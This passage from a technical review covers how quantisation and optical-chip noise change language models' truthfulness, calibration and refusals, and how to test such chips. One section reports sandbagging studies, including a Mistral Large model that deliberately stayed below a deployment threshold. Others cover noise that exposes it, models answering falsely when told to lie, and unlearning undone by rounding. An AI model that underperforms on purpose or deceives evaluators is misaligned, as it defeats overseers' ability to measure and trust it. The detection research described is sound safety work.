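| 16 bits | 97.2% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2 bits, one codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
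| 2 bits, two codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% |

The version with two codebooks did no better than chance at judging negated statements, so it had lost the ability to judge them, regardless of its willingness to tell the truth. (Fu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the other 2-bit version in their text, but their tabulated results indicate it was this one.) At 4 bits the losses were small for Llama, but losses also depended on the quantization method. On statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose to 93.4% with GPTQ.

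The share of truthful written answers is a poor guide on its own, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The 2-bit version with one codebook was about as truthful as the original, but far more of its answers were informative. It may have become less evasive, a change that the truthfulness score does not show.

Some of the knowledge that seemed lost at 2 bits was probably still there. Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, a method that compares the predictions of different layers to bring out facts the model has learned. With ordinary decoding, the version with two codebooks scored 8.0 points below the original on the multiple-choice questions. With DoLa on both models, the gap shrank to 2.7 points.

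### Willingness to state falsehoods

Fu and colleagues also told the models to lie, with instructions such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." These prompts often led the models to label true statements false. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. In the upper layers of both the original and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost always right, even when the prompt told the model to lie.

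The models therefore still encoded the truth when they gave false answers. Fu and colleagues describe quantised models as very susceptible to such prompts but also report that the prompts worked on full-precision models, so rounding does not seem to be the cause. A model that lies when openly told to may just be following instructions, so a user who insists on a false claim would be a better test of honesty.

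On an optical chip, testers would need to ask each neutral question several times to find the model's usual answer before checking whether pressure changes it. If dynamic noise makes a model's neutral answers differ between two identical runs 6% of the time, and its answers under pressure differ from its neutral ones 10% of the time, much of that difference is noise. The chip has affected the model's apparent knowledge if the usual neutral answer differs from the digital model's, and its honesty if only the answer under pressure differs.

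### When noise raises a score

Noise can also improve a model's performance if the model was holding back. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do it to avoid regulation, or a model might do it because a high score would have consequences that it was trying to avoid. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed to detect sandbagging by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and computing

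$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

The researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, usually with five random seeds at each step. The best accuracy is therefore the highest score among about 500 altered copies of the model. The table gives some of the ratios, along with the same model's ratio under normal conditions.

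| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school science | Prompt | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | Prompt | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | Prompt | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Training | 5.00 | 1.00 |
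| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Training | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, 30 mathematics problems | Incentive | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The models trained to underperform were password-locked, so they did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was asked for its best work, but it then read a developer's note saying that a model too good at arithmetic would not be deployed. It solved two thirds of the problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all of them. The original model's reasoning mentioned the need to stay below the threshold, while the two noisy copies just answered the questions.

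The smaller ratios on the mathematics problems are more convincing than the largest ratio, Phi-3-medium's 10.29, because the mathematics problems offer no options to guess from. Phi-3-medium's score with noise can't have exceeded 100%, so it must have scored below 10% without noise. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so noise that made the model stop following its instructions and guess would have more than doubled its score without revealing any knowledge.

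A ratio based on the best of 500 copies is also a poor guide to an average copy, and a chip with static errors is equivalent to only one copy. Tice and colleagues checked how often one random seed was enough, though they still chose the best noise level for each seed. On average, the sandbagging model improved by more than the normal model's largest gain in 82% of cases, ranging from 61% for Llama to 100% for the password-locked Mistral.

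For Llama 3 8B on a broad set of exam questions, the noise level that best revealed hidden knowledge was 0.0012. If the model's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, that is a relative error of 6%, or about 4.9 effective bits by the stricter definition. Many optical chips are at least that noisy, so a model that hid its knowledge of weapons in a digital test might reveal some of it on an optical chip.

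Later attempts were less successful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The researchers tried weight noise after the game, and it gave an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where the models held back and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. That gap is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models that were prompted to sandbag, so trained sandbagging may be harder to disrupt, though Tice and colleagues' two password-locked models improved a great deal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested noise in activations, which resembles detector noise more closely. Adding it to one layer in each of three secret-keeping models did not significantly help auditors work out the secrets from the replies.

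Rounding can restore knowledge in a different way, by undoing unlearning, which is extra training that makes a model forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that retained 13% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but about 89% once its weights were rounded. The researchers attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.034, for example, rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns both values into 0.03 and erases the change. A random error wouldn't erase it, because adding the same error to both values leaves them 0.003 apart. On an optical chip, coarse converters are therefore a more likely cause of this failure than badly set heaters.

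### How noise changes confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the most common measure of calibration. But a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often also report a ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

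When a question has two possible answers, the model gives the first a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its margin in favour of that answer. Dynamic noise adds a random number $\varepsilon$, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, to $z$ on each run, so the average probability over many runs is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z+\varepsilon)]$.

This average has no simple exact formula, but $\sigma(z)$ is close to the normal curve $\Phi(\lambda z)$. At zero, the first has slope $1/4$ and the second $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slopes match if $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$. Now $\Phi(\lambda(z+\varepsilon))$ is the chance that a standard normal number $u$ falls below $\lambda(z+\varepsilon)$. Averaging over the noise gives the chance that $u - \lambda\varepsilon$ falls below $\lambda z$. Since $u - \lambda\varepsilon$ is normal with variance $1 + \lambda^2 s^2$,

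$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z+\varepsilon)] \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda z}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 s^2}}\right) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

With $z = 2$ and $s = 1.5$, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.81.

This softening appears only in the average. In any single run, the noise can move the probability either way, for example up to 0.97 with noise of +1.5 or down to 0.62 with noise of −1.5. A user sees the softer figure only by averaging the probabilities from several runs or by sampling many answers and counting them.

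Whether softening helps depends on how well calibrated the model was without noise. Suppose it is right on 88% of questions like this one, which matches its confidence without noise. Averaging many noisy runs doesn't change its top answer, so it is still right 88% of the time, but its confidence falls to 81%, making it underconfident by 7 points. In a single noisy run, the top answer changes 9% of the time, which lowers accuracy to 81%. Average confidence in each run's top answer is about 84%, so the model is overconfident by about 3 points. If the model was overconfident to begin with, averaging can bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

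Static error doesn't soften the probability in this way. If a badly set weight shifts $z$ from 2 to −1, the model is 73% confident in the other answer every time. Repeating the run a hundred times would only make the mistake look more reliable. Averaging over several chips with unrelated faults would soften the probability, but a customer with one machine can't do that.

### Measured calibration

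Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, directly compare rounding with static random noise. They asked two small Qwen3 models 1,200 multiple-choice questions, once with the weights rounded to 4 bits and once with Gaussian errors of the same size. The errors were about 11% of the size of the weights, or 4.0 effective bits by the stricter definition.

| Model and weights | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Ranking score |
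|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, original | 67.6% | 49.4% | 18.2 | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, rounded | 68.3% | 35.1% | 33.2 | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, random error | 60.9% | 38.6% | 22.4 | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 91.4% | 67.4% | 24.0 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, rounded | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, random error | 81.9% | 50.0% | 31.9 | 69.2% |

Both models were overconfident before anyone altered them, and both kinds of error made this worse. Rounding lowered accuracy but hardly changed confidence. At 6 and 8 bits, it changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 1.5 points. The random error also lowered confidence, by 7 and 10 points. Because this error was static, averaging can't explain the drop, so the error probably weakened the signals inside the network that favor one answer over another. Accuracy fell by more than confidence, and the ECE rose.

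Each row with random error shows a single draw, and other draws can differ a good deal. A second draw gave the smaller model an accuracy of 33.4% instead of 38.6%. Khan and colleagues also measured how often each question's answer changed when they reordered the options. These rates had a correlation of only 0.15 between the two draws, so a list of unreliable questions from one chip might be of little use for another.

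Part of the overconfidence came from a bias toward option A, which the smaller model chose 78% of the time after rounding, whatever the question. Khan and colleagues showed each question with the options in four different orders and averaged the probabilities. This moved the correct answer relative to the fixed bias, so the bias cancelled out and the ECE fell from 33.2 to 8.7 points, though the method took four runs per question. Repeating the identical prompt would not have helped, because the error was the same on every run.

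Abbas and colleagues found a similar cause in their own models. Rounding had biased the two models with the largest reported calibration losses towards one response. Across 80 comparisons, 11 changes in ECE had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Some of the 11 were increases and others were decreases. Some of the changes are therefore probably real, but 4-bit or 8-bit rounding doesn't consistently make small models more overconfident.

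Larger models show no uniform pattern either. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that 4-bit GPTQ made models less confident in both their correct and wrong answers. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), average confidence was mostly stable at 4 bits, but Llama 2 7B's confidence fell by 13% on a test about toxic text and by 11% on one about everyday physics. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have successfully recalibrated quantised models, which suggests that the distortion is systematic. Recalibration usually rescales all of a model's confidence in the same way, so it can correct general overconfidence but can't identify the questions on which a chip's static error has made the model confidently wrong.

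### Device noise as a measure of doubt

Some engineers build optical hardware that makes use of its noise. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each uncertain weight or activation instead of a fixed value. It processes the same input several times with fresh random draws, and if the results disagree, it treats the input as unfamiliar. Digital chips have to generate the random numbers for these draws, whereas light fluctuates randomly on its own. The network in *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (2024) takes its randomness from a fluctuating light source. A photonic prototype described in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) accurately sorted handwritten digits into nine classes and clearly separated them from unfamiliar data.

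The usual measure of disagreement is

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\overline{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where $p$ is the list of output probabilities from one run, the bars denote averages over runs, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If two runs both give 50% to each of two answers, the disagreement is zero, because the question itself looks ambiguous. If one run gives 99% to the first answer and the other gives 99% to the second, the average is again 50% each, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. A single run would have looked very confident.

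This works only if the noise is the right size. Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated the limits of real photonic devices on an image classifier. The classifier's ability to recognise unfamiliar images fell by less than 5% as long as inputs had at least 4 bits and, in one design, the hardware could keep relative activation noise below 45%. Their reference chip can set that noise between 23% and 47%. Training sets the noise level within the range the hardware allows.

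Researchers have done similar work with electronic devices. *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) uses the randomness of resistive memory cells. *Device Stochasticity Directly Implements Bayesian Sampling in Spiking Neurons* (Zheng, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses magnetic devices that switch at random, and its network still classified 96.2% of handwritten digits correctly with weight noise of 0.20. All of these networks are small classifiers trained to use the noise. A chat model trained on digital hardware was not trained this way, so fluctuations in its output on an optical chip may reflect the quality of the chip's detectors more than any uncertainty about the answer.

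Deliberate noise does help language models in software. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) describes adding noise to a model's activations, sampling several answers and treating disagreement as a sign that the model is making something up. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) reports better uncertainty estimates from adding Gaussian noise to adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. In both cases the researchers controlled the noise. The hallucination detector uses the same random draw in every layer it disturbs, because independent draws may cancel out. Noise from the light detectors on an optical chip would be independent from layer to layer, so it might be less informative. A laboratory could test this by running each question through the chip 20 times and checking whether the answers vary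 more on questions the model gets wrong. A product that relied on such repeats would lose much of the energy saving that makes optical chips attractive.

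## Training and testing methods meant to keep behaviour stable

Repeating every question to cope with noise takes a lot of computation, so several groups have tried to train models that tolerate it. They ran their trials of chat models on digital machines, and used optical hardware, or noise measured on it, only with models that analyse images. IBM's hardware-aware training, which kept refusal rates steady on simulated memory chips, is still the closest thing to a safety-tested remedy.

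### Refinement after safety training

Liu and colleagues proposed adding a short stage to safety training, which they call refinement. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the safety loss (a measure of how far the model is from giving the desired replies) at the current weights and takes a step downhill. Refinement tries out random changes instead. The software picks a random direction $v$, shifts the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\beta$ along it and then the same distance the other way, and measures the loss $f$ at both points:

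$$g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v) - f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

It averages $g$ over eight directions and moves the weights a little way against the result. On average, this follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of $f$ over random shifts around $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\beta v)] \approx f(\theta) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\times(\text{total curvature of } f \text{ at } \theta)$$

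Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.10, but randomly shifting the weights raises the loss to 0.50 for the first set and only 0.12 for the second. Ordinary training rates them equally, while refinement favours the second. The shifts were about 0.001 per weight. If the weights are typically about 0.02 in size, that is a 5% error, similar to that of a chip with 5.2 effective bits.

Refinement changes only the layers most sensitive to random noise and rounding, which are four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues gave this model 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then 10 steps of refinement. The table shows the attack success rate, measured with the HarmBench classifier.

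| Disturbance | Original model | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

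Ordinary safety training produced most of the gain, accounting for 11.0 of the 13.3 points with weights and activations at 4 bits. Refinement added the other 2.3 points, or about seven fewer harmful replies out of 300, which is less than one standard error if we treat the two sets of replies as independent. A small benefit is still plausible, because refinement helped in four of the five disturbed conditions and did no harm in the fifth. Ten steps of refinement also worked better than ten more steps of ordinary training.

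Some of the gain under rounding may be due to chance. Refining all the layers hardly changed the model. With weight noise of $\sigma = 2$, its perplexity moved from 21.7101 to 21.7099 and all three judges gave the same scores as before. Yet with 4-bit weights, its attack success rate fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. Even a tiny change can push some weights across a rounding boundary and change the rounding error, and Kaya found that different errors of the same size can move a model's behaviour by several points in either direction. Results from different choices of layers fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues picked layers by two other criteria, attack success with weights and activations at 4 bits was 16.7% and 19.3%, worse than with no refinement. With weight noise of $\sigma = 2$, all three choices of layers gave 10.7%.

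Activation noise, the condition most relevant to optical detectors, was not used in training or in choosing the layers. Activation noise of 10% raised the attack success rate by 15.0 points in the original model, 14.4 points after safety training and 12.9 points after refinement. Safety training lowered the attack success rate without noise but left the model almost as sensitive to activation noise as before.

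Refinement added 152 seconds to the 1,147 seconds of safety training and needed a third as much memory. Average task accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.5% during safety training and then stayed there. Liu and colleagues don't report over-refusal, which is a serious gap because extra safety training can make a model refuse more requests of every kind.

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes a related method that shifts only the weights most important to safety, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This prepares the model for the worst nearby error instead of a typical one.

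### Quantisation methods that protect refusals

Converter rounding is the same on every chip of a given design, so a developer can prepare for it on a digital machine. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repairs a model after rounding. The original and rounded models answer the same prompts, and the rounded model is then trained to prefer the original's replies to its own. The training changes only the 60% of weights that matter most to safety, as measured by the size of each weight times the slope of the loss.

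In Llama 2 7B, attack success rates were 17% to 42% with four existing 4-bit methods and 1.8% with Q-resafe. At 2 bits, they were 37% to 82% with the existing methods and 12.4% with Q-resafe. Rounding probably didn't cause all of this damage, because the worst 4-bit method also fine-tunes the model on harmless chat data, and its 8-bit version was almost as unsafe, at 41.7%. Ordinary preference training, which updates all the weights, repaired that method's damage as well as Q-resafe, which updates only selected weights, but it took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2.

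In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used 8-bit rounding to repair models that had lost refusals through fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their software then adjusted the scaling factors and clipping limits used in rounding to keep the activations for harmless prompts close to their old values and push those for harmful prompts further to the harmful side. One version of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on data that included 5% harmful examples, gave harmful replies to 40.4% of test requests before the repair and 7.9% after. Its task accuracy fell by less than a point. Repairing a model of this size took 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

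This method shows that scaling factors and clipping limits can greatly change a model's refusals, although it repairs fine-tuning damage and so provides little evidence about hardware noise. Optical chips have similar settings in front of their converters, and an engineer who tuned those settings only for accuracy could change refusals by accident.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the model from before safety training as an example to avoid. Their method adjusts transformations that would cancel out exactly without rounding, and chooses them to minimise

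$$D(p_{\text{tuned}}, p_{\text{rounded}}) - \alpha\, D(p_{\text{pretrained}}, p_{\text{rounded}})$$

where $D$ measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the tuned model finds likeliest, and the second covers the 500 on which the tuned and pretrained models disagree most. If the pretrained model would begin a reply with "Sure" and the tuned one with "Sorry", the second term penalises a rounded model that drifts back towards "Sure".

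With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench using Wee and colleagues' method, compared with 57.5% using the best existing method and 62.6% without rounding. Their method took about 26 minutes instead of 22 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The score rose and fell between 58.1% and 60.1% as the researchers varied $\alpha$, and they chose the value with the highest score, so part of the gain may be chance. SafetyBench also mainly tests safety knowledge, and Kharinaev and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can become less likely to refuse without losing that knowledge. Wee and colleagues also measured attack success for one model, Qwen2 7B, and their method did best there too.

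### Training for optical noise

Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Bound Transformers*, prepared image-recognition models for a chip made of microrings. They based their noise model on measurements of ring arrays, and included fabrication errors, heat leaking between rings and laser fluctuations. Attention in a transformer depends on which score is highest, so their training adds a penalty if the top score's lead $m$ over a close rival is too small for the noise $s$ in that lead. By the end of training the target is

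$$\frac{m}{s} \ge 1.645$$

which means at most a 5% chance that noise reverses the order. This is the same formula as for refusal margins. A second change corrects normalisation, which would otherwise mistake noise for signal and shrink the real signal too much.

Under very strong fabrication noise, one classifier's accuracy on small photographs fell from 97.9% to 50.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the noise switched on again gave nearly all the benefit, raising accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for the full method. At the noise levels that the measurements support, accuracy was about 97% without any remedy. A developer could apply the same penalty to the margin by which a chat model favours refusal over compliance, but the published tests cover only vision.

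Training with noise works less well if the chip's noise later changes. Working only in simulation, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, found that image classifiers trained at one noise level lost accuracy at others. Their remedy is to vary the strength of the noise during training, which takes no extra time. They compared both methods with the ideal of training a separate network for every noise level. Across a range of levels, standard noisy training reached 72.3% of the ideal's accuracy on one set of small photographs, and varied noise reached 97.3%. On a harder set, the figures were 38.5% and 89.9%.

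*Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a real optical chip. Like refinement, the training method favours weights for which nearby settings also give a low loss, but it checks the worst nearby setting instead of random ones. The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and ran them on a microring chip. At 22 °C, the temperature at which they had measured the rings, accuracy was 97% with sharpness-aware training and 80% with standard training. When they varied the temperature between 21 and 23 °C, the standard network's accuracy fell as low as 7%, while the sharpness-aware network kept its accuracy. With the temperature control removed, in a room at 20 °C, the sharpness-aware network was 91% accurate and the standard one 52%.

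The experiment used only four rings, so it was far smaller than a chat model. Wang and colleagues also found in their simulations that this kind of training helped less than ordinary noisy training. Still, this kind of training is the only remedy here that worked despite an unplanned change on real optical hardware.

| Method | Tested on safety? | Tested on real optical hardware? | Tested on errors it was not trained for? |
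|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, harmful requests | No | Yes, activation noise |
| Q-resafe | Yes, harmful requests | No | No |
| Q-realign | Yes, harmful requests | No | No |
| Contrastive loss (Wee and colleagues) | Mostly safety knowledge | No | No |
| *Light-Bound Transformers* | No | Simulation based on measured rings | No |
| Varied training noise (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, other noise strengths |
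| Sharpness-aware training (Xu, Luo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, temperature |

### A test for a real chip

A developer who used one of these remedies would still have to test the result on the chip, and should first write down how large a change it would accept. Companies often say compressed models show "negligible degradation", and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists 17 such claims. It argues that each needs a declared margin, a statistical test and a sample large enough to rule out a bigger difference. If the margin is 3 percentage points, the chip passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change in its refusal rate lies above −3. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would almost never find one.

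The same prompts would then go through several set-ups:

| Set-up | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Digital machine, 16 bits | The reference behaviour |
| Digital machine, 8 bits | How much a mild change of number format alters replies |
| One chip, repeated runs | Dynamic noise |
| Several chips, averages of repeated runs | Static error |
| The same chips at other temperatures, and months later | Drift and ageing |

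The 8-bit control, which Kaya also used, matters because many individual replies change even when overall behaviour does not. Across 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the share of answers that changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and working out the sample size in advance. If a share $c$ of $n$ prompts switches between refusal and answer, the standard error of the net change is about $\sqrt{c/n}$. With 10% of prompts switching, estimating the net change to within 3 points at 95% confidence takes

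$$n = 0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 427$$

harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and the same number of harmless prompts that resemble them. TruthfulQA's 817 questions could supply both a truthfulness score and, through the model's answer probabilities, a calibration error.

Repeated runs make the comparison more precise. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers on a 164-question test typically cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Repeated runs also separate static differences between chips from noise that varies between runs. If refusal rates from single runs have a standard deviation of 6.7 points across chips, and repeated runs on one chip have a standard deviation of 2 points, the static differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.7^2 - 2^2} \approx 6.4$ points. The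 laboratory should also report how many harmful prompts got an answer at least once, since averages don't show this.

The figure of 6.7 points comes from IBM's simulated chips running Phi-3. If real devices vary as much, estimating their mean refusal rate to within 3 points at 95% confidence takes

$$D = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 6.7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 19.2$$

or about 20 devices. Because the laboratory has to estimate the standard deviation from the same devices, 22 would be safer. If training reduced the variation to 2.5 points, as IBM's did, six would be enough. Reprogramming one chip 20 times could replace 20 chips if the errors arise when the hardware sets the weights, but it would miss manufacturing faults that stay with the chip.

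The average result across devices can be good even when some devices fail. If 20 randomly chosen devices all pass, up to 14% of the production run could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires testing 59 devices with no failures.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that noise in analog accelerators changes with temperature, voltage and age. In an earlier experiment that Xu, Luo and colleagues describe, a change of just 0.2 °C reduced a microring network's accuracy from a theoretical 99% to 67%. Even after a pass, the laboratory should therefore repeat at least part of the test at the lowest and highest temperatures the manufacturer allows, after recalibration, and after months of use.

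A smaller test could show when a full retest is necessary. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares text samples from a running service with those from a reference model. With about 10 samples per prompt, the test detected various alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. It also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced different text from Meta's published weights. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports a detection rate below 20% when a service replaced a small model with a quantised copy, and false alarms caused by software differences. An operator should therefore compare a chip's output with its own earlier output, using the same software, and should not treat a pass as proof that refusals are unchanged.

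### Cost and the alternatives

Generating the text is affordable, although manufacturers may object that all this costs too much. With 854 prompts, five runs and 22 devices, the main refusal test needs about 94,000 replies, fewer than a third of the 322,000 that Prasad and Pal collected for their study of quantisation and temperature. At 300 tokens each, the replies total 28 million tokens, or 0.14% of the number IBM used to retrain each of its models. Getting hold of 22 devices is much harder while optical systems are new and scarce.

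A pilot would help a laboratory avoid wasting effort. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small first study to find out where the variation comes from. In its examples, one or two factors usually accounted for most of it, most often the choice of judge, and extra repetitions mattered much less. For $D$ devices with $R$ runs each, the standard error of the mean refusal rate is

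$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{device}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{D R}}$$

With the 6.4 and 2 points from the example above, running 20 devices once each gives a standard error of 1.5 points, while running four devices five times each gives 3.2 points, although both take 20 runs. A laboratory with a fixed budget should therefore use as many devices as it can and repeat runs on only a few of them.

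Manufacturers could also try to make the errors too small to matter. Where photon noise is the limit, however, each additional effective bit takes four times as much light. Better converters also use more energy, and in the *Light-Bound Transformers* design, the analog-to-digital converters already use more than any other part, at least for the smallest model. Extra converter bits also don't correct a badly set weight.

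Another option is to run the most sensitive parts of a model digitally. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) keeps the 60% of weights most important to safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The resulting models resisted harmful instructions better than ordinarily rounded ones, and often better than the originals. But they average 11.2 bits per weight. If optics used 90% less energy than digital hardware, as Lumai claims its system can, running 60% of the work digitally would reduce the saving to 36%. The important weights are also scattered through the matrices, which would make the work awkward to split. Whole layers are easier to separate. If only the four of Llama 3's 32 layers that Liu and colleagues selected ran digitally, the system would still save 79% of the energy. But studies disagree about which layers to choose, and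 errors from the other 28 would remain.

An operator could instead leave the chip as it is and have a separate model on digital hardware check each reply. There appears to be no published test of such a filter with a chat model on analog hardware. In principle the approach is attractive because the chip's errors can't affect the filter's calculations, and the filter can be much smaller than the chat model. If noise raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 6% and the filter caught 80% of them, 1.2% would reach users, which is less than the original 2%. But the filter would not answer harmless questions that the chat model had wrongly refused, or correct a confident mistake about a medicine.
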